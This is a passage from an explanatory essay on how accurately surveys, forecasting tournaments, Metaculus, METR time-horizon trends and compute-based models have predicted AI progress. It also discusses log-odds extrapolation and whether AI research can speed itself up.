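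Experts who answered in 2025 had more evidence, including AI's gold medals at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. This has now happened, so the median forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. The most confident quarter score 0.04 or better, and the least confident quarter score 0.49 or worse. Even the optimists were probably surprised by how soon it happened, because a 60% chance spread evenly over the years to 2040 implies only about 6% in the first year.

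One mathematician among the panel's sceptics reasonably noted that Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take up an entire career and remain unsolved. Todd similarly worried about the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He forecast a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for which he would score 0.86.

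Eric Schmidt came much closer with a forecast he made in July 2025, fourteen months before the Navier–Stokes result. Gary Marcus dismissed that forecast as fantasy. If his verdict is read as a 1% chance, it would score 0.98, close to the worst possible. Schmidt deserves credit, but one success doesn't show that his judgement is better in general. People who usually expect rapid progress will seem right about whichever field moves fastest, but they looked foolish about robotaxis.

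### Why knowing the field wasn't enough

Mathematicians were astonished too, which suggests that AI researchers weren't surprised simply because they knew too little mathematics. OpenAI released solutions to many more open problems on 6 October, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses over the following days. Tim Santens wrote of one result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that "I thought [it] was complete science fiction". Six weeks later, Alpöge had a proof of the full hypothesis.

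Another of the mathematicians, Roman Sauer, described a favourite trick that uses a construction from one branch of mathematics in unexpected places. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, "could not be farther apart". Some problems may have stayed open because no one person knew all the relevant techniques, which is much less of an obstacle for a model trained on most of the literature. A specialist who judges a problem's difficulty by how long it has resisted other specialists can easily miss this.

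People also tend to assume that whatever is hardest for them will be hardest for machines. The 2016 answers reflect this, with a median wait of 40 years for machines that could do every task better than people, but 50 years for machines that could prove and generate top theorems. These answers are inconsistent, because proving and generating theorems is one of the tasks people do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls a similar view among academic computer scientists twenty years ago, when even the most sceptical would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium problem.

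Mathematics is unusually easy for machines in one respect. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can make many attempts and learn reliably which ones worked. A researcher who considered how easily a machine can get feedback, rather than how clever a person has to be, would have ranked the milestones differently and moved laundry down the list, because a robot has to practise on real shirts.

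The survey takes about a quarter of an hour, which doesn't encourage that sort of analysis. Armstrong and Sotala thought good judgement needs quick feedback on forecasts, and researchers get little of that in their daily work. AI Impacts lists "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions among the survey's main limitations. It defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that it is useful to know researchers don't share a confident one.

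Correcting the 2047 date by the same factor as the mathematics forecast would put HLMI in the mid-2020s, which is plainly wrong. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. Even great progress in mathematics doesn't bring that date forward if the last obstacle is fixing roofs. The surveys' errors also ran in both directions, with forecasts that were decades too late for proving theorems and too early for folding laundry.

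## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments try to give participants a reason to be accurate, whereas a researcher who spends 15 minutes on a survey loses nothing if the answers are wrong. The organisers write resolvable questions, score the forecasts and reward the people who do best. To make a question resolvable, they might replace "When will AI match mathematicians?" with the narrower "When will an AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?" Participants explain their reasoning, read one another's and can revise their forecasts.

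Tournaments also show who forecasts well. In a series on world politics that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, researchers called the most accurate 2% of each year's participants superforecasters. The group kept forecasting well in later years. But most of their record is on near-term political and economic events, so nobody knew whether they would be as good at forecasting AI.

Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so some tournaments use reciprocal scoring for these questions. Each participant predicts what other skilled forecasters will say, and the closest predictions win. The method is meant to reward working out what a careful person would conclude from the evidence, but it equally rewards anticipating a mistake that everyone shares.

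### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team.

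Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports forecasts of when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn an old Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the median of the nine AI experts who answered was 2046. Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and five AI experts gave 9%.

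In a questionnaire after the tournament, without prizes or teamwork, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. These answers are inconsistent, because a later deadline can't make an event less likely. Forecasters with excellent records were therefore no more immune than AI researchers to the effects of question wording.

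When the institute checked the results after July 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of them were about what AI could do, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
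| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

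Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The climate questions help explain why. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and carbon capture, which made their errors smaller on AI but larger on carbon capture. Some of their advantage on AI may have come from general optimism about their own subject. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

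### Why debate didn't close the gap

Hadshar reports that the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. There were only nine experts, so one or two changes of mind could explain the growth. The two groups' medians were still 14 years apart at the end.

The teams' written arguments suggest why. People who expected AI soon pointed to impressive recent progress and to scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as developers use more data and computing power. Their opponents replied that a few good years are weak evidence about the long run, and that the scaling laws might stop holding. Nobody could settle this in 2022. Both sides could accept every published result and still disagree about whether the progress would continue.

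Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned about this three months before the tournament began, arguing that tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. A follow-up study supported their argument. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds, but they disagreed mostly about what would happen later, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

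The tournament's results so far don't show who is right about the long run either. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk.

### The expert panel since 2025

In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to run for three years. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. For many questions, forecasters give a median and a lower and upper figure to show how unsure they are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

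Forecasts differed little between types of expert. Forecasting Research Institute researchers made 408 comparisons between the expert groups and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the common belief that economists are more sceptical about AI than people in the industry. But only 20 of the industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparisons could easily miss a difference confined to that group.

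The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert in its LEAP survey saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. If every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, the average answer would be 23%, even though nobody saw any chance of a majority choosing "rapid". The institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* and in its report.

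The panel answered a clearer question about AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

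The experts' 2050 date for AGI applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century. Once the other 20% are included, the chance of AGI is roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The chance by December 2031 must be lower still, so the typical expert thinks the five-year claim about ability is unlikely to come true. This version of the claim is also demanding, since a system that failed in a single occupation would not qualify.

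The same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. This outcome is close to the definition of transformative AI, and they think it more likely than AGI by about the same date. They may reasonably expect AI to transform society without matching professionals at everything, or they may have answered two related questions without comparing their answers.

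Superforecasters' conditional median for AGI is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The comparison is loose because the people and the questions have changed, but AI progress over the past four years seems to have narrowed the gap more than four months of debate did.

### Forecasts beside outcomes

Todd, the writer who reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, joined the panel in August 2025. He has published some of his own forecasts and the panel's alongside the actual outcomes.

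| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of US work that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
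| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, whose median expert expected 75% in 2030. But AI came close to his 2030 figure more than three years early. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected many of its problems, and scores rose across the board. Forecasters in 2025 were predicting scores on the uncorrected version, which could mark a right answer wrong. The correction can't explain all of Todd's error, because AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, above his forecast for a year later.

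The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes four times out of five. When the panel forecast it in spring 2026, the latest figure was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already most of the increase the panel expected over eight months, and some panellists had not yet answered.

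The forecast for AI-assisted work was also too low, but only because the forecasters had started from a bad number. The institute told them that AI assisted 2% of work hours in November 2024, and they predicted that this share would double to 4%. The economists who produced the 2% estimate later revised their range, and its new midpoint was 4.1%. On the revised figures, the share grew by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%, so the forecasters had overestimated the growth.

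How far the superforecasters' revenue forecast missed depends on accounting. When a cloud company resells access to a model and keeps a share, the developer can count everything the customer paid or only what it receives. In October, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than the $70 billion widely reported in September, a story that AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also lists. The higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion gives a total of $135 billion with OpenAI's higher figure and $115 billion with the lower one. Cutting Anthropic's revenue by the same proportion as OpenAI's brings the total to about $96 billion, but that cut is a guess, because the two companies may rely on partners to different degrees. The superforecasters' $90 billion was too low in all three cases, but the error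 ranges from serious ($45 billion) to trivial (about $6 billion).

They may also have underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. In a survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), their median date for AI to beat their score on a forecasting benchmark was 2028. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute judged that AI had probably drawn level with skilled forecasters on that benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a separate contest gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The latest gap could easily be due to chance. The 2028 forecast is still open because it was about AI beating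 the superforecasters' score, not matching it.

### Why straight lines are too slow for low scores

Todd blames some of his errors on how he extended trends. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will predict far too little progress from a low starting score.

Suppose a model solves 2% of a benchmark's problems and a year later its successor solves 5%. A straight line adds three points every year. The alternative is to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so the odds have grown by a factor of 49/19, or about 2.6. If they keep growing by that factor, the two forecasts soon separate:

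| Year | Straight line | Constant growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 3 | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 14% | 47% |
| 5 | 17% | 70% |
| 6 | 20% | 86% |

Forecasters call the second method a log-odds line because the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rises by the same amount each year, here about 0.95. The method makes sense if most problems on a benchmark are of medium difficulty. A steadily improving model first solves a few easy problems, then the large group of medium ones, and slows down on the hardest. The method also never predicts a score above 100%, as a straight line can.

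Epoch AI gives the best FrontierMath score near the end of 2024 as 2%, or 24% once OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o3, and the best score at the end of 2025 as 40.7%. A straight line through 24% and 40.7% predicts 53% by the end of September 2026, and a log-odds line predicts 55%, both far below the 94% that AI reached. Starting from 2% instead, the straight line predicts 70% and the log-odds line 91%. Using log-odds improves the forecast a great deal when the starting score is very low, but hardly at all when it is in the middle of the range. Counting o3 or leaving it out changed the forecast more than the choice of line did, and a forecaster at the time had no obvious way to decide whether to count it.

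### Metaculus and its moving date

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus, which combines them into one distribution and scores them for accuracy. Its best-known AI question is when developers will announce the first "general AI system". In 2020 the median answer was about 2070. By 26 February 2026 it was April 2033, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. By mid-2026 it was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That distribution implies about a 55% chance of an announcement by December 2031.

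The date has moved later as well as earlier. Another Longterm Wiki page, from when o3 was among the strongest models, gives the median as mid-2030, so it moved almost three years later before moving back. Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports a forecast of January 2026 for that question. No such system had appeared by the end of that month, and by mid-2026 the median was September 2027.

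Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to unmask it with difficult questions and can send text, images and audio. The system also has to do well on exam questions and programming problems, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. None of the conditions involves doing a job, so a system could replace most office workers and still fail because it couldn't assemble the car, or meet every condition and be unable to run a project for a month. This is probably one reason the Metaculus date is about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's. Another is that Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, so people who take AGI seriously are likely to be overrepresented.

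In separate questions about the economy, Metaculus forecasters expect the world economy to grow by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. That is more than double the usual rate but far below the tenfold increase that modellers often use to define transformative AI. They also expect only about 40% of American adults to have jobs, down from roughly 60% today. Only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the jobs question, compared with 1,900 for the AGI date.

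Crowds of this kind are often reliable on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. In general, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. This good average result is weak support for a forecast of when a single unprecedented event will happen.

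### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. He wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". The same people who badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability judged its economic impact correctly. Moving every AI forecast earlier to correct for the error about mathematics would have made the economic forecasts worse.

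A rule that assumes no change would have had the same success, and such rules did well in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters usually start from how often things have changed in the past. This works well for slow-moving quantities like employment but badly for benchmarks that can go from 2% to 94% in two years. The economic forecasts haven't yet been tested in a period of rapid economic change.

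The panel's forecast for office work will be a better test. In 2025 the median expert predicted that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on the existing trend. The experts expected AI to slow hiring noticeably but not to reduce the number of jobs. At Davos, Amodei predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within five years, by January 2031. Both forecasts could come true only if firms hired enough experienced staff to make up for the lost junior jobs. Employment statistics by age should show whether that happens.

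## Extrapolating measured trends in AI ability

Surveys and tournaments collect people's judgements about the future. Some forecasters instead measure how fast AI has been improving and extend the trend. This still requires judgement, because they have to choose what to measure and how much of the past to use. They most often extend the trend in time horizons, a measure METR introduced in 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

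Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

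METR then hired skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Next, each AI system attempted every task about eight times. Systems fail more often on longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each system's results:

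p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a system with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks.

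These percentages are averages over very different tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster.

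In 2019, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. Later models have reached hours:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

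The first four estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set to 228 tasks. The last comes from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours.

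The ranges have widened because few of the tasks are long enough for the newest models to fail them. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. With so little data on long tasks, the choice of statistical method matters more. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

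METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is close to the top of the range Cotra gave in January.

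### Extending the line to December 2031

The original trend, from 2019 to early 2025, had a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. METR recalculated it in January and got 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days when counting only models since 2023 and 89 days when counting only those since 2024.

If the horizon was five hours in December 2025 and doubles every seven months, it will be 5 × 2^(72/7), or about 6,200 hours, in December 2031. That is about three working years of 2,000 hours each. If it doubles every four months, it will be over a million hours. The table also restarts the calculation from the latest figure, assuming that a work week is 40 hours and that the figure refers to a 50% success rate.

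| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours in December 2025 | 6,200 hours (3 years) | 1.3 million hours (660 years) | 5.2 million hours (2,600 years) |
| 40 hours in November 2026 | 17,000 hours (8 years) | 1.6 million hours (780 years) | 5.0 million hours (2,500 years) |

The starting point makes little difference in the two faster columns, because an increase from five hours to 40 in eleven months is already a doubling about every 3.7 months. If the starting point is off by a factor of two, every later date moves by one doubling time, which is only a few months. An error in the rate compounds, so changing the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies the first row's result by about 210.

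The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adjusted for differences in people's speed and for their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a 10% error in a four-month doubling time changes the 2031 figure three- or fourfold. The analysis also couldn't rule out that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the estimated doubling time.

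A bigger uncertainty is whether the recent pace will last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes, tasks get steadily harder as they get longer. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Models made the easier gain between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. It can't explain the later rise from five hours to 40.

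*METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but part of that rise might be noise. According to discussion of the post, 50% horizons had begun to grow faster than 80% horizons, although the two had always moved together. One suggested explanation was that measurement error had inflated the latest 50% figures.

The largest numbers in the table describe tasks that METR couldn't measure. A forty-year career is about 80,000 hours, so nobody could time a person on a million-hour task. METR also doesn't count a job as long if many people could split it into independent pieces. A more sensible milestone is a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon reaches that length in mid-2028 at the fastest rate in the table and in early 2030 at the slowest. AI could miss this milestone by the December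 2031 deadline only if the trend slowed to well below its long-run average, or if the 40-hour figure is far too high.

### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's professionals came to each task with no background knowledge, like a new contractor. When METR tried the same method on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor a 40-hour week could therefore take an experienced employee only two to eight hours, so an AI that can do it can't necessarily do a task that would take the employee a week.

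The tasks also come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but it was improving about as fast on both. This suggests that AI will learn to do messier tasks later rather than fail to learn them, at least when the tasks are still tidy enough to score.

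These trends may not hold for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success at such work is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, so it lacks the automatic checks that helped AI learn mathematics.

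METR also has too few tasks to measure whether AI can succeed 99% of the time, which an employer may need if it works unsupervised. If the curve from the earlier example held up to 99%, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. For the same models, benchmark scores imply 80% horizons (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no AI could reach 80% at any task length. The benchmark horizons are also estimates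 from an index of test scores, because METR has not measured all these models.

Even if the 33-fold gap is real, it would not by itself mean a long delay. Closing it would take five doublings, or between 18 months and three years at the rates in the table. This estimate assumes that the horizon for real work grows as fast as METR's, but Naam reports that OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October. Four months of data from one company can't show whether that difference in growth rates will persist, but if it does, it will affect the length of the delay far more than the current gap.

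Outside software, METR has found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A claim about "almost every field" depends most on the shortest horizons.

### How quickly hard tests fell

Many benchmarks report only the percentage of correct answers, without recording how long anyone took. Scores on two recent benchmarks designed to be very hard for AI have risen quickly.

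ARC-AGI-3 places an AI in small interactive games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in their 2025 paper on the exam, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

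The improvement is enormous, but not all of it comes from the models. The choice of setup alone made a 30-point difference on ARC-AGI-3, and Fable 5.2 had tools for the exam. Kwa and colleagues also point out that the exam's makers removed questions that the best models of the time could answer. Its first scores were therefore low by design, and a trend extrapolated from them partly reflects how the test was built.

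Benchmarks can also understate or overstate progress. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems answer nearly every question correctly. Further progress is then hard to see, because the difference between scores of 98% and 99% may only reflect a few questions with wrong answer keys. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then remember an answer instead of working it out, which makes progress look faster than it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with secret questions or new questions every month.

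AI models have proved open problems in mathematics, which had no existing answers to memorize, so the recent progress in reasoning is not an illusion created by leaked tests. But benchmarks over-represent tasks that are easy to score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

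### Forecasting from computing power

Other forecasters start with the inputs to AI, mainly the computing power used to train it (compute). The best-known model of this kind is Biological Anchors, which Cotra built for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model.

Cotra used biology to roughly estimate how much compute training transformative AI would take. One low guess was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most of the weight to guesses in between, based on the compute needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra then projected how quickly the amount of compute developers could afford would grow, and got a median date of around 2050.

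Three inputs determined that growth. The table translates Cotra's assumptions into yearly factors and compares them with later estimates by Epoch AI's researchers.

| Input | Assumption in 2020 | Growth per year | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.3 times | About the same |
| Spending on the largest training run | Doubles every 2 years | 1.4 times | About 2.4 times |
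| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | 1.3 times | About 2.8 times |

The first two assumptions together imply that training compute grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year. It has grown by a factor of four to five a year, because companies spent more and ran their chips for longer. Algorithms have also improved much faster than assumed, with the compute needed for a given performance halving about every eight months.

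A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Cotra's three assumptions multiply to about 2.5 times a year, so over the 30 years to 2050 the effective amount of compute grows about 500 billion times. If training compute instead grows 4.5 times a year and algorithms 2.8 times, the combined rate is about 12.7 times a year. Effective compute then reaches the same level in less than 11 years, around the end of 2030. Correcting only one of the two errors moves the date to the mid-2030s, so both were important. (The full model also limited spending to a share of the economy, which this calculation leaves out.)

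The corrected date is only as reliable as the guess about how much compute transformative AI requires, and Cotra's guesses spanned 17 orders of magnitude. An error in that guess matters less when compute grows faster. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, the date moves by almost eight years at the 2020 rates but by less than three at the actual ones. However, the actual rates can't continue for long. If costs keep rising by a factor of 2.4 a year, the successor to a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $80 billion in five years. The model therefore implies that transformative AI is unusually likely to arrive in the next few years. If it hasn't arrived by the time funding runs short, the wait could be much longer.

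Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that, unlike Cotra's, accounted for AI speeding up AI research before it can do all of that research. In Davidson's model, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks involved in improving software and chips. This makes AI improve faster, so it can take over still more tasks. Davidson's central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20% of all cognitive tasks and AI that could do 100%.

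### Whether AI research can speed itself up

People who expect AI to keep improving now disagree mainly about how strong this feedback loop is. In one simple scenario, AI fully automates AI research while the number of chips stays the same, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 13 months, and the result is an intelligence explosion. If each takes 25% longer, because researchers find the easy improvements first, ten doublings take more than eight years and progress keeps slowing.

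The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. The speed-up surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

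Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Independent investigators with access to a company's internal data are still a better source than the company itself, but the wide range matters as much as the headline figure.

Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop with three links: more capable AI does more research work, that work increases total research, and more research produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger. A shortage of compute could break the loop at the second link, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

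If researchers spend half their time thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments, AI that does all the thinking and coding instantly will only double their speed. If they spend a tenth of their time waiting, it can make them at most ten times faster. A roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is therefore hard to reconcile with the strictest bottleneck theories, and Davidson thinks it rules them out. But progress could still hit a bottleneck at three or five times the old pace, which he always considered more plausible. He expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion, and says the evidence on an explosion "could go either way".

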